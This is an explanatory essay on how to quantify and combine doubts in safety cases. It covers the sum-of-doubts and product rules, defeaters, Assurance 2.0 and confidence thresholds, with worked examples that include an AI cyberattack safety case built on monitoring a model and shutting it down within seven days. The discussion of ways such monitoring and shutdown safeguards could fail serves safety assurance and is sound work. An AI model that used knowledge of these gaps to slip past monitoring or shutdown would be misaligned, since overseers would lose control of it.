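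The argument turned out to have a flaw. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. If such collisions usually destroyed planets, anyone alive to consider the question would still be on one that had survived by chance. Their corrected analysis put the risk even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, but that result depends on further premises about how planets form.

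The Large Hadron Collider prompted similar fears about black holes. Ord and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running it. Destroying the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive, so the probability of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If there was a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety argument was flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought assuming such a low figure would be overly bold without a substantial argument.

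*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the physicists who analysed the black hole risk, put it below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. It also quotes the physicist Lisa Randall, who said in another context that a prediction of low risk is meaningless if its assumptions are much more uncertain than the risk. "Meaningless" is too strong, since a good argument can still be a reason to think the risk is low. But if there is a one in a million chance that the argument is wrong, and a one in a million chance of disaster if it is, the overall risk is about one in a trillion, whether the calculation gave 10⁻²⁰ or 10⁻⁴⁰.

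Ord and colleagues argue that when a report estimates a risk to be close to zero, the true figure can be much higher but only slightly lower, so a flaw could have made the report understate the risk by far more than it could have overstated it. They also argue that this reasoning does not rule out every action on the grounds that even dropping a pencil might somehow destroy the world. Without any plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out.

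They also apply the argument to itself. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the original figure of one in a billion stands. The remaining 10% chance that the figure should be one in a million still raises the overall estimate to about one in 10 million.

Safety engineers have similar worries about their own assessments. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly an assessment can fail. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) says that expensive analyses are often wrong when they conclude that accidents are improbable enough for a system to be authorised.

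### Claiming less than the evidence suggests

One response to doubt is to argue for a strong claim and then rely on a weaker one. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain was originally meant to have protection software that failed at most once in 10,000 times it was needed. Experts could not agree that the evidence was good enough. A review found that 1 in 1,000 would be sufficient, partly because a simpler backup system could support a stronger claim. The regulators accepted the software on that basis.

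*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes assessors who were reasonably confident of 1 in 10,000, so they claimed only 1 in 1,000 and then treated that figure as true. Nobody had stated how confident the assessors were or needed to be.

Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, had worked out when such reasoning is safe. Suppose an expert has a doubt of x that a system's probability of failure is below y, and can't say anything more precise. In the worst case, the probability is exactly y if the expert is right, and the system always fails if the expert is wrong. The overall probability of failure is therefore at most:

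(1 − x) × y + x = x + y − xy

The expert needs 99.91% confidence in an argument for 1 in 10,000 to claim a probability below 1 in 1,000. The required confidence is the same as in the monitoring example because the three probabilities in the formula are each ten times larger, which leaves the fraction unchanged.

The claimed probability of failure cannot be lower than the expert's doubt. To claim a failure probability of 1 in 100,000, the expert would need more than 99.999% confidence that it is even lower. Bloomfield and colleagues think experts are unlikely to express so much confidence, and that nobody would believe them if they did.

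It may be too pessimistic to assume that the system always fails if the expert is wrong. If the expert could show that the estimate of 1 in 10,000 was off by at most a factor of 100, the required confidence would fall from 99.91% to about 91%. Bloomfield and colleagues mention assuming this kind of limit on the error but warn that it is harder to defend.

Even moderate doubt can affect the overall probability of failure. Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 experts to judge a safety system from a detailed description. Three had serious doubts and gave it a very high failure rate. The other nine were about 90% confident that it would fail less than once in every 100 times it was needed, but their beliefs implied an overall probability of failure of about 1 in 100. Most of that risk came from the small chance that the system was much worse.

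A record of working without failure helps because it makes the worst possibilities much less likely. Bishop and colleagues calculated what an expert could safely claim after starting with some confidence that the probability of failure was below 0.0005:

| Uses without failure | Starting confidence 90% | Starting confidence 95% | Starting confidence 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.010 |
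| 10 | 0.0042 | 0.0023 | 0.0009 |
| 50 | 0.0013 | 0.0009 | 0.0006 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

These figures assume that the tests resemble real use and that someone would notice every failure. The safe claim never falls below 0.0005, however long the record, unless the expert says more about how likely the system is to be better than that, for example by starting with some credence that it has no faults.

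Bishop and colleagues conclude that the bound can be useful with such a record but is too conservative without one. A record is easier to build for software that faces thousands of similar situations than for a premise about rare events. For example, a company can't test its response to 50 unprecedented cyberattacks before releasing a model.

### When a risk limit and expected value disagree

A premise can be certain enough to satisfy a risk limit but too doubtful to act on, or the reverse. Suppose an accident would cost £1 billion, and a release brings the same benefit whether or not one happens. The release has a positive expected value when the probability of an accident is below the benefit divided by £1 billion. The expected-value rule therefore works like a risk limit that rises with the benefit.

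The table uses the monitoring example. The risk is 1 in 100,000 if monitoring works and 1 in 10 if it doesn't, and the regulator's limit is 1 in 10,000.

| Benefit of release | Highest risk worth taking | Credence needed for expected value | Credence needed for the regulator's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 99.99% | 99.91% |
| £100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 99.91% | 99.91% |
| £1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 99.01% | 99.91% |

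With a benefit of £1 million and a credence of 99.5%, the developer would expect to gain about £490,000 after subtracting the expected cost of an accident, but the risk would be five times the regulator's limit. With a benefit of £20,000 and a credence of 99.95%, the risk would be within the limit, but the developer would expect to lose about £40,000.

A developer that has to satisfy both rules needs the higher of the two credences they require. Meeting the limit isn't enough, because a risk within it may still not be worth taking.

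A fixed limit on risk can do harm when the existing option is also dangerous. If patients face a 1 in 5,000 risk of death under their current treatment, a new system with a risk of 1 in 8,000 would save lives but exceed a limit of 1 in 10,000. A regulator could avoid this by comparing the new risk with the existing one.

### Adding doubts about several premises

Most safety cases depend on several premises being true together. Suppose there are two, each with a doubt of 10%. Imagine 100 equally likely situations, in which each premise is false in 10. If the premises are never false together, at least one is false in 20 of the situations. If they are always false together, the number is 10. Adding the doubts can overstate the chance that something is wrong, because it counts any overlap twice, but can never understate it. This gives a lower bound on the confidence that all n premises are true:

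confidence ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

This is the sum-of-doubts bound. If the premises are independent, meaning that learning whether some of them are true tells you nothing about the rest, the product rule gives the exact figure:

confidence = (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × … × (1 − dₙ)

| How the two 10% doubts are related | Chance that at least one premise is false | Confidence that both are true |
|---|---|---|
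| Never false together | 20% | 80% |
| Independent | 19% | 81% |
| Always false together | 10% | 90% |

The sum of doubts is exact when no two premises can be false together, and the bound holds however the doubts are related. Barrett and colleagues, who used both rules on part of their case about AI-enabled cyberattacks, mistakenly write that the sum is exact when the doubts are independent and that the bound assumes independence.

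They also treat confidence in the conclusion as equal to confidence that all the premises are true. Confidence in the conclusion can be higher, because it may be true even when the argument for it fails. For example, monitoring might take two days to detect an attack instead of one, but the company might take the model offline quickly enough that the whole response still fits within seven days.

The part of the case they examined has seven components: three claims about detecting an attack and responding to it, and four side-claims linking these to their evidence and to the conclusion. They gave the claims illustrative credences of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, and the side-claims credences between 0.7 and 0.9. The doubts add up to 1.5, so the sum-of-doubts bound is -0.5, which they round up to 0. The product rule gives 0.17.

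These results are less contradictory than they look. Adding up the doubts shows only that the confidence is at least 0, which is true of any probability. The confidence also can't exceed 0.6, the credence in the weakest component. Narrowing this range requires knowing how the doubts are related.

The two rules nearly agree when every doubt is small. Barrett and colleagues calculate that for 95% confidence in all seven components, each needs a credence of about 99.3% under either rule. They expect this to be extremely difficult, and the seven components are only a small part of a full safety case. The monitoring example has a much stricter requirement, because its risk limit calls for 99.91% confidence overall. If that depended on seven premises with equal doubts, each would need a credence of about 99.987%, or a doubt of about 1 in 7,800.

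| Number of premises | Credence in each for 95% overall | Credence in each for 99.91% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99.91% |
| 7 | 99.3% | 99.987% |
| 20 | 99.75% | 99.9955% |
| 100 | 99.95% | 99.9991% |

The developer can divide the doubt unequally among the premises. If the total can be at most 0.0009, the developer could allow 0.0006 for the hardest premise to test and 0.00005 for each of the other six.

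A safety case can also allow more doubt about a premise whose failure would do less harm. Suppose a case has only two premises, and they can't fail together. The risk of an accident is 1 in 10 if the first is false, 1 in 1,000 if the second is false, and 1 in 100,000 if both are true. A doubt of 0.0005 about the first premise and 0.02 about the second gives an overall risk of about 0.8 in 10,000, which is within the limit of 1 in 10,000. The developer would have to check that the premises can't fail together, because the combination might be worse than either failure alone.

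### Why each premise can pass while the whole case fails

Suppose a release is worth £10 million if seven independent premises are all true and loses £190 million otherwise. The confidence threshold is 0.95, and the developer has a credence of 0.98 in each premise. If the developer tests one premise while taking the other six for granted, it calculates an expected value of £6 million, whichever premise it tests. But the probability that all seven are true is only about 0.87, so the release has an expected loss of about £16 million.

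Two puzzles in philosophy have the same structure. In Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox, exactly one ticket out of 1,000 will win. Someone who accepts every claim with a probability of at least 0.99 will accept that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on for every ticket. Together, these claims imply that no ticket will win, which is certainly false.

In the preface paradox, which David Makinson described in 1965, an author believes every statement in their book but writes in the preface that the book probably contains mistakes. If the book makes 1,000 independent statements and each has a 99.5% chance of being true, the chance that the book contains at least one mistake is over 99%. The author has good reason to believe each statement and also to believe that at least one is false.

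The puzzles differ in how the doubts are related. Two tickets can't both win, so adding the doubts is exact and gives zero confidence that every ticket will lose. The product rule would give about 37%, because it wrongly treats the tickets as independent. A book can contain several mistakes, so adding the doubts about its statements would overstate the chance that it contains at least one.

Kyburg's solution, one of several that philosophers have proposed, was to reject the principle that a person who accepts two claims must also accept that both are true together. On this view, an engineer may rely on each premise for some purpose without relying on the whole list. A safety case can't use this solution, because its conclusion depends on all the premises being true together. The developer therefore has to apply the threshold to the premises taken together, even if different teams check them.

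### Doubts with a common cause

Premises in a safety case are rarely independent. Barrett and colleagues point out that the same people, budget and research might support monitoring, revising the safety case and shutting the model down. If the company cuts that budget, all three safeguards could fail.

Suppose there are seven premises, each with a 1% chance of being false. If they are independent, the probability that all are true is 93.2%. If half of each 1% comes from a single cause that would make all seven false, and the rest is independent, the probability rises to 96.1%. If the common cause accounts for all of the doubt, it is 99%.

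A common cause makes the argument more likely to be right, but it can also make a failure much more harmful. Suppose the probability of an accident is 1% if some but not all of the premises are false, and 50% if all of them are. The doubts add about 0.07 percentage points to the risk when they are independent, and about 0.28, four times as much, when half of each doubt comes from the common cause.

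A reviewer therefore needs to ask how likely each premise is to be true and what could make several of them false at once. Otherwise, a developer might appear to improve its safety case by making every safeguard depend on one team.

### Several arguments for the same premise

Additional arguments raise confidence in a claim when any one of them would be enough to support it. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche, 2015) considers a claim with two independent supports. If confidence is 0.5 in one and 0.75 in the other, the chance that both fail is 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.125, so confidence in the claim is 0.875. If the claim needed both supports, multiplying the two confidence values would give only 0.375.

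The later analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider combined three arguments. The first was that any black holes would quickly evaporate. The second was that if they didn't, they would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, and cosmic rays would then have produced charged black holes that got trapped in the Earth or in stars. The third was that even if both of these arguments were wrong, the long lives of certain dense stars would show that black holes couldn't consume the Earth quickly. Ord and colleagues consider the three arguments together much stronger than any one alone.

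Adding arguments helps less if they can fail for the same reason. Suppose two arguments each have a 10% chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both arguments are flawed is 1%. If each argument's 10% includes a 5% chance of a flaw they share, the chance that both are flawed rises to about 5.3%. Adding more arguments with the same weakness could never bring it below 5%. In the cyberattack case, for example, dark-web chat groups and other companies' threat reports could both miss an attacker who works alone and leaves no trace.

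Engineers face the same difficulty with backup components. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) have little doubt that a differently designed backup makes a system more reliable, but say it is very difficult to work out by how much. They warn against assuming that the components fail independently. Bloomfield and colleagues found in 2007 that official guidance recommended a second line of argument without explaining how much confidence it would add.

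### Whether a more thorough case deserves less confidence

Under both rules, adding an uncertain premise always reduces the calculated confidence. Barrett and colleagues note that a thorough safety case can therefore score lower than a careless one. A developer could raise its score by leaving out the premises most likely to be false.

Suppose a team has a credence of 0.95 that it can shut a model down within a day. It then divides that claim into three premises: the switch works, someone with authority is available, and the company is willing to use it. If the team has a credence of 0.97 in each premise and treats them as independent, multiplying them gives a credence of about 0.91 in a successful shutdown. If the three premises cover everything a shutdown requires, 0.95 and 0.91 are estimates of the same event and can't both be right. The team may have overlooked something in the first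 estimate, or its doubts about the three premises may be too high or may overlap.

The short version of the case was no safer, because the shutdown always depended on all three premises. A reviewer comparing two safety cases should ask which doubts the shorter one leaves out, rather than just prefer the higher score. Further tests of the switch should raise the team's credence in that premise, which would offset some of the doubt that listing it revealed.

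Barrett and colleagues took both rules from Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Bloomfield and Rushby (2024). It lets assessors raise the calculated confidence by hand when a detailed argument deserves more. Barrett and colleagues worry that such adjustments are subjective and make assessments hard to compare. An adjustment is easier to justify if the assessor can explain which doubts overlap. Even then, confidence that all the premises are true can't exceed the credence in the weakest one.

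### Whether the numbers are only guesses

The calculations are only as reliable as the credences people put into them. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed 12 methods of calculating confidence and, for nine of them, found examples that gave implausible results. For two of the other three, they found no worked example they could reproduce.

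Most researchers who proposed these methods showed only that their method gave a sensible answer in one example. Two groups offered more evidence. One tested its method on 31 master's students, but may have used the same data to design the method and to check it. The other surveyed 21 safety experts after a presentation, and 13 agreed that its method would make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway point out that these experts had no data on whether it did.

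One common fault was that a method could hide missing or unfavourable evidence, as a simple average can. If a developer has full confidence that it has dealt with nine hazards and none that it has dealt with the tenth, its average confidence is 90%, although the tenth hazard could still kill someone. The sum of doubts and the product rule both give a confidence of zero here, so they avoid this fault, but they can't correct a credence that is wrong to begin with.

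*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the use of rough probabilities. Engineers who warned that the space shuttle Challenger might explode had no large statistical trials to rely on. When people have to choose, and doing nothing is one of the options, they have to use the best judgements available. The decision remains uncertain even if they refuse to state a probability.

Barrett and colleagues tried to make such judgements more consistent by having language models play a panel of experts. They ran the procedure ten times for each of eight doubts about the cyberattack case. The average estimates ranged from 19% to 73%, and the standard deviation between runs was between 4 and 7 percentage points. The procedure is therefore fairly repeatable, but it may still be inaccurate, because every run could make the same mistake.

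Some newer methods separate a lack of evidence from evidence that a claim is false. Herd and colleagues divide each opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With their standard settings, eight successful tests and no failures give a belief of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2, while 98 successes alone give 0.98 and 0.02. Four successes and four failures give a belief and a disbelief of 0.4 each, from which a reviewer can learn much more than from a single probability of 0.5. Their method can also keep a conclusion conditional on its assumptions.

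The method also includes doubt about each step of the argument. In a small worked example, Herd and colleagues assigned a belief of 0.95 to each step from a true premise to its conclusion. Even with full confidence in all the evidence, belief in the top-level claim was only 0.86. With weaker evidence, belief fell to 0.74, disbelief was 0.05 and uncertainty was 0.21.

Herd and colleagues acknowledge that some of their calculations assume the pieces of evidence are independent, although measurements often rely on the same dataset or AI model. The method also needs more human judgements as the argument grows. It makes the sources of doubt easier to see, but they demonstrated it only on an invented example, so it doesn't yet meet Graydon and Holloway's demand for evidence that such methods give trustworthy results.

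Rough numbers can be enough to settle a decision. Suppose experts agree only that the doubt about each of seven premises is between 0.1% and 1%, and the risk limit allows a total doubt of at most 0.09%. Even if every doubt is at the bottom of that range and all seven overlap completely, the total is 0.1%, which is too high. The developer would have to find better evidence, reduce the risk the system would pose if a premise failed, or make a weaker safety claim.

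## Settling a premise by answering objections instead of assigning a probability

A developer who cannot defend a probability for a premise can still look for reasons to doubt it and try to answer them. This is the main idea of Assurance 2.0, the method from which Barrett and colleagues took their rules for combining doubts. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) treats probabilities as a secondary check. It mainly requires a safety case to be indefeasible, meaning no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion.

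An indefeasible case can still contain doubts. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), which first proposed the method, requires people to know about each remaining doubt, examine it and decide what to do about it. Suppose an aircraft can fly safely with one failed sensor, and past flights suggest that two sensors almost never fail together. The safety case can be indefeasible if the engineers have considered a double failure and accepted the risk, but not if they never thought of it.

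Bloomfield and Rushby rely on argument partly because testing can't establish very high levels of safety. Airliners must have no more than about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Without other information, a system that has run for a given time without failing has only about a 50% chance of running that long again. Engineers would therefore have to test it for about a billion hours, or 115,000 years. If they already have good reason to be 95% confident that it contains no critical faults, the same test can support a prediction for a period about ten times as long.

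### Weighing evidence and closing gaps

Assurance 2.0 separates what a piece of evidence measures from what it means. For example, during the Second World War, the US Army Air Force asked statisticians where to add armour to its planes. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot of fuselage and 1.11 per square foot of engine. This didn't mean the fuselage needed armour most, because the figures left out planes that had crashed after heavy engine damage. Abraham Wald therefore recommended putting armour where the returning planes had the fewest holes.

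A record showing that monitoring caught every known attack within a day is weak evidence that it catches all attacks that quickly, because the record leaves out attacks that nobody noticed. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. Suppose a developer has a credence of 0.6 that monitoring detects all novel attacks within a day. If a clean record is certain when the claim is true and 80% likely when it is false, seeing one should raise the credence only to about 0.65.

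The developer could instead ask colleagues to stage 20 unfamiliar attacks in secret. If inadequate monitoring had only a 10% chance of catching them all in time, a perfect result would raise the credence from 0.6 to about 0.94. That figure might be too high, since colleagues can stage only the attacks they can think of.

A developer may use a claim as a premise only if the evidence for it is strong enough. Barrett and colleagues point out that Bloomfield and Rushby do not say how strong it must be, presumably because that depends on the system and what could go wrong.

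Each reasoning step should then be deductive, so that its conclusion must be true if its premises are. If the premises only suggest the conclusion, Bloomfield and Rushby say that the step is either fallacious or missing a premise. For example, an argument that a system is safe because engineers have dealt with fire, flooding and power failure needs a side-claim that there are no other hazards, alone or in combination. While the case is incomplete, its writers can mark such a gap with a placeholder claim that something is missing. The lack of evidence for the placeholder reminds them that the case is unfinished.

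### Following one doubt through the argument

Defeaters can target different parts of an argument. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes three types, which all apply to the premise that monitoring detects novel attacks within a day:

- A rebutting defeater gives a reason to think the claim is false, such as a recent attack that went unnoticed for months.
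- An undermining defeater gives a reason to distrust the evidence, such as companies leaving embarrassing attacks out of their threat reports.
- An undercutting defeater identifies a flaw in the inference, such as using a record of familiar attacks to predict the detection of unfamiliar ones.

Barrett and colleagues recommend a search for defeaters first by the team writing the case, then by colleagues who did not work on it, and then by outsiders. In one example they cite, an external review of a missile defence system found a risk of inadvertent launch. Someone involved in the review attributed the finding partly to the reviewers' different mindset, since they were not trying to confirm that the system was safe.

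Suppose a reviewer objects that attackers can hide for months. As soon as the reviewer attaches this doubt to the one-day premise, the premise counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it: that the developer can detect an attack and shut the model down within seven days, that the model poses no risk of novel attacks, and that releasing it poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Whether they stay unsupported depends on what the investigation finds.

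| Result | One-day premise | Claims above it | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doubt is still open | Unsupported | Unsupported | Investigate further |
| The doubt is refuted | Supported again | Supported again | Keep a record of the doubt and the answer |
| The doubt is sustained | Unsupported | Unsupported | Change the argument or the system |
| The exact opposite of the premise is sustained | False | Unsupported | Change the argument or the system |
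| The developer accepts a residual doubt | Treated as supported | Treated as supported | Show that the risk is small enough |

Even if the reviewer is right that attackers can hide for months, the objection shows only that the premise that monitoring detects all novel attacks within a day is unsupported, because those attackers might still fail to hide from this developer. To show that the premise is false, someone would have to show that some novel attacks go undetected for longer than a day. Even then, the seven-day claim would be unsupported rather than false, because the other steps might be quick enough to make up for slower detection.

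A developer may refute a doubt by challenging it with another defeater. For instance, the developer might show that every attack in the reviewer's examples happened before companies began sharing threat reports. If that answer holds up under scrutiny, the original argument is restored. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest keeping the exchange in the file, where a later reviewer with the same question may find the answer.

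### Doubts that remain

A developer may accept a defeater as a residual doubt if the risk it poses is small enough. Bloomfield and Rushby combine the likelihood of having misjudged the doubt with its worst possible consequences, and compare the result with a "threshold for concern". They distinguish four levels of severity:

- **Significant:** A single doubt is above the threshold. The developer must eliminate it or reduce the risk.
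- **Minor:** One such doubt is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it.
- **Manageable:** The developer has shown that a group of minor doubts is below the threshold in total.
- **Negligible:** The doubts are so trivial that even a large number of them stays below the threshold.

Once the objections have been answered, any doubts that remain must be manageable or negligible. Suppose each minor doubt adds at most 1 in 100,000 to the yearly probability of an accident, and the threshold for concern is 1 in 5,000. Ten such doubts add at most 1 in 10,000, which is acceptable. A hundred could add 1 in 1,000, five times the threshold.

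Bloomfield and Rushby sorted residual doubts into three kinds by what they are about, and Barrett and colleagues tentatively added a fourth, contextual doubt.

| Kind of doubt | What might be wrong | Example from the seven-day argument |
|---|---|---|
| Deductiveness | The premises may not guarantee the conclusion | There may be a short delay between detection and shutdown |
| Evidential | The evidence may have a minor weakness, perhaps affecting several items | Most threat reports come from large companies |
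| Interior | A logically valid step may not suit the actual use | The shutdown procedure may not cover a copy of the model that a partner runs |
| Contextual | Outside conditions may differ or change | Attackers may acquire new tools after release |

Contextual doubt overlaps with the other kinds of doubt, since new tools could also make old evidence less relevant. It is still worth listing separately because a developer can't remove it by improving the argument and may have to keep checking conditions after release.

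Barrett and colleagues tried to treat the doubt about one-day detection as residual. For illustration, they assumed that the doubt was minor and concerned how quickly monitoring detects attacks, not whether it detects them at all. Under the method, the developer sets the doubt about timing aside, weighs the remaining evidence and decides separately whether to accept the risk. But this premise is mostly about timing, so evidence that monitoring eventually detects attacks does not support a one-day limit, or a seven-day claim that depends on adding up the times.

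They also found it hard to see how anyone could assess the risk. The safety case relies on monitoring because nobody can test a model for unforeseen kinds of attack. To accept a doubt about the monitoring, experts would have to estimate how likely those attacks are to go unnoticed and how much harm they would do. Barrett and colleagues expect this difficulty to arise for other AI risks too, and suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, the ability to recover from harm that nobody foresaw.

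### Counting the objections a developer has answered

Eliminative argumentation starts with the claim that a system is unsafe and tries to refute it by ruling out every reason it might be true. Francis Bacon proposed testing scientific theories this way in 1620, and Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein adapted the method for safety cases. They also proposed measuring confidence by counting how many of the identified defeaters, or reasons for doubt, have been resolved (described in Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024, *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*). If engineers have identified ten defeaters and resolved eight, their confidence is "eight out of ten", which should not be read as a probability of 0.8.

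The count shows how much work remains, but it gives a fatal defeater the same weight as a trivial one. A team that has answered 99 small objections and left one serious one open would score 99 out of 100. Its score would also fall if it found another problem, even though finding problems is the purpose of the method. Some practitioners interviewed by Diemert and colleagues noticed that authors can often reword an ordinary claim as a defeater, which could make a case look more thoroughly tested than it is.

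Researchers disagree about whether resolving a defeater should increase confidence or only restore it, and Barrett and colleagues leave the question open. The answer seems to depend on whether the original credence already allowed for the defeater. Suppose a team has a credence of 0.9 in a premise, and half of its 10% doubt comes from one suspected fault. Ruling out that fault should raise the credence to 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947. If nobody had thought of the fault, the team's credence should fall when someone raises it and roughly recover when someone rules it out. The team might even end up less confident than before, because overlooking one fault suggests that it has overlooked others.

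### Setting the rigour by the severity of failure

Many industries decide how much assurance a system needs without assigning a probability to each premise. They sort systems or components into levels by the risk they pose, and require more work at higher levels. The levels run from E up to A in the standard for aircraft software, from 1 to 4 in a general standard for programmable electronics, and from A to D in the standard for cars. For aircraft software, levels A to C require both high-level and detailed requirements, so engineers can check the program in small steps. Level D requires only high-level requirements, so each check covers a larger step and gives less confidence.

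Bloomfield and Rushby want the argument to be logically sound at every level. At lower levels, they would accept weaker evidence or more readily count minor defeaters as resolved. A developer can also make a more modest claim. In their example, engineers who are 90% confident that a component meets level 3 might become 99% confident that it exceeds level 2, given some further modelling and assumptions.

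Levels are easier to apply than a separate threshold for each premise, and they stop a developer from choosing a low standard for a dangerous system. But a level based on the harm from failure does not reflect how much good the system would do or whether a safer alternative exists, both of which affect the confidence threshold. Barrett and colleagues point out that no comparable standard exists for the most advanced AI systems, so their developers have to decide how much assurance is enough.

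### What practitioners do

Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had worked on real safety cases or similar arguments, in industries including cars, aviation and defence. All 19 had used some form of review to gain confidence in a case, 12 had used defeaters and 9 had used checklists. Only 2 had used a numerical method on a real system. Thirteen had a negative opinion of numerical methods and 1 had a positive one.

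One interviewee's organisation had produced a safety case for each release of a product. When it first searched for defeaters, it found about 25 problems it had not seen before, around 12 of which were hard to fix. This suggests that searching for defeaters can reveal faults that ordinary review misses, but it is one person's account, and the organisation did not compare the search with a second ordinary review.

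Some of the interviewees' complaints about numbers were practical. One method needs four numbers for each item at the bottom of an argument and three for each claim above, so a case with 500 items and claims in total would need between 1,500 and 2,000 numbers. Ten interviewees said the results were hard to interpret. If a calculation gives 0.82, as in an example from Diemert and colleagues, someone still has to decide whether that is enough to deploy the system, and whether 0.87 would be. A confidence threshold could settle this if the number were reliable, but many interviewees doubted that it would be. Nine worried that different assessors would reach different results, though this problem also affects written judgements.

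Interviewees said there was no clear point at which to stop looking for defeaters. Bloomfield and Rushby propose stopping at indefeasibility, when no credible doubt remains, but a team can't observe that it has reached this point. It can only become more confident that it has as the search continues, and it still has to decide how much confidence is enough.

The interviews show what these 19 people had tried, but not how common each practice is, because Diemert and colleagues recruited them from their own professional networks. Only 6 said they had used confidence assessments to support a decision to deploy a system, while 14 said they had used them to communicate with decision-makers and others with an interest in the system.

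Some interviewees were unsure whether to leave resolved defeaters in a finished case, since unfamiliar readers might take them as signs of weakness. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording each defeater on a card, with the reason for raising or dismissing it, the assumptions behind that judgement and the potential impact. Reviewers could then check the dismissals and reopen a doubt if an assumption stopped being true. On a card for the one-day premise, a developer might write that it dismissed the doubt about hidden attackers because last year's record was clean. The developer would also have to list the assumption that the record includes attacks nobody noticed, which a reviewer could immediately see is false.

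### How "credible" and "minor" depend on the cost of error

A developer who settles a premise by answering objections must still decide how confident to be, because it has to judge what counts as "credible" or "minor". It cannot tell whether a doubt "could change the conclusion" without knowing how much would be lost if the premise were false. Suppose an objection has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. If relying on the premise could lose 99 times as much as it could gain, the developer can tolerate a doubt of 1 in 100, so the objection would not change the decision. If it could lose 9,999 times as much, the developer can tolerate a doubt of only 1 in 10,000, and the same objection would rule out the release.

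Bloomfield and Rushby define residual doubts by their risk, and in their paper on AI assurance they say that an evaluation needs more confidence when the system is more critical. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) say that because nobody can eliminate uncertainty, developers set a threshold that balances cost and confidence. This threshold is often informal, "if stated at all", which makes it hard to challenge. Two reviewers could both call a doubt minor while one means 1 in 100 and the other 1 in 100,000. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a similar failure before the Bay of Pigs invasion, when people interpreted the phrase "fair chance" in different ways.

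Bloomfield and Rushby still put logic first because a probability means little if the argument is unsound. Suppose a team has a credence of 0.99 in each of the three sub-claims about detecting an attack, revising the safety case and shutting the model down. It treats them as independent and calculates 0.97 for the seven-day claim. If the team has left out the side-claim that rules out delays between the steps, that figure could be far too high, and more careful estimates of the three sub-claims would not correct it. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that the methods Graydon and Holloway criticised gave implausible results because they were meant to measure confidence and check the logic at the same time.

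This is a good reason to check the argument before calculating anything, but it doesn't remove the need for a threshold. *Assessing Confidence in Assurance 2.0* describes soundness as a yes-or-no measurement. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that if engineers replaced a demanding software test with an easier one and lowered the evidence requirement to match, the case would still be sound but deserve less confidence. A board needs to know about that difference. Judging a case sound also requires people to decide whether the evidence is strong enough, which is the same question Rudner raised about accepting a hypothesis.

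The method is therefore best used to find out what could be wrong before estimating how likely it is. Once a developer has answered the objections it can, it should state, at least roughly, how likely each remaining doubt is to be correct and how serious the consequences would be, along with the threshold it used to call the doubt minor. Bloomfield and Rushby now recommend a similar order, in which developers assign numbers after assessing the logic and searching for defeaters. They no longer recommend the product rule or the sum of doubts for general use, because both largely ignore why an argument has several premises. Two premises might, for instance, cover different situations or support the same claim in different ways.

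### When only a range of credence can be defended

Experts may still disagree after answering every objection they can. If their credences are all on the same side of the confidence threshold, the disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If some are above it and others below, the developer needs a rule for deciding whether to treat the premise as settled.

Suppose a company is deciding how widely to use an AI coding agent. The premise is that its reviewers catch every serious flaw, and experts can defend credences from 0.85 to 0.99. If the premise is true, the company would gain £10 million by using the agent for all its software, or £6 million by using it only for internal tools. If the premise is false, it would lose £40 million with the wider use, or £5 million with the internal use. The wider use has the higher expected value only if the credence is above 35/39, or about 0.897, which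 lies within the experts' range.

| Assumption about the premise | All software | Internal tools only | No use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence of 0.85 | £2.5 million | £4.35 million | £0 |
| Credence of 0.92 | £6 million | £5.12 million | £0 |
| Credence of 0.99 | £9.5 million | £5.89 million | £0 |
| The premise is false | −£40 million | −£5 million | £0 |

Under a cautious rule, the company would take the lowest credence anyone can defend, 0.85, and use the agent only for internal tools. An expected-value rule requires a single credence. If the company took the midpoint of the range, 0.92, it would use the agent for all software. Under a worst-case rule, the company would compare the options as if the premise were false, so it would not use the agent at all.

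The result of the expected-value rule depends on how the company weights its experts. If the company gave three-quarters of the weight to the expert who assigns 0.85 and the rest to the one who assigns 0.99, its credence would be 0.885 and it should use the agent only for internal tools. A company that wanted the wider release could choose weights that favoured it.

The worst-case rule avoids that problem only by ignoring the evidence, as in the earlier example of three kinds of release. It can still favour acting over doing nothing. For example, a hospital might find that its current method of diagnosis would harm more patients than a new system would, even if the new system's safety premise were false.

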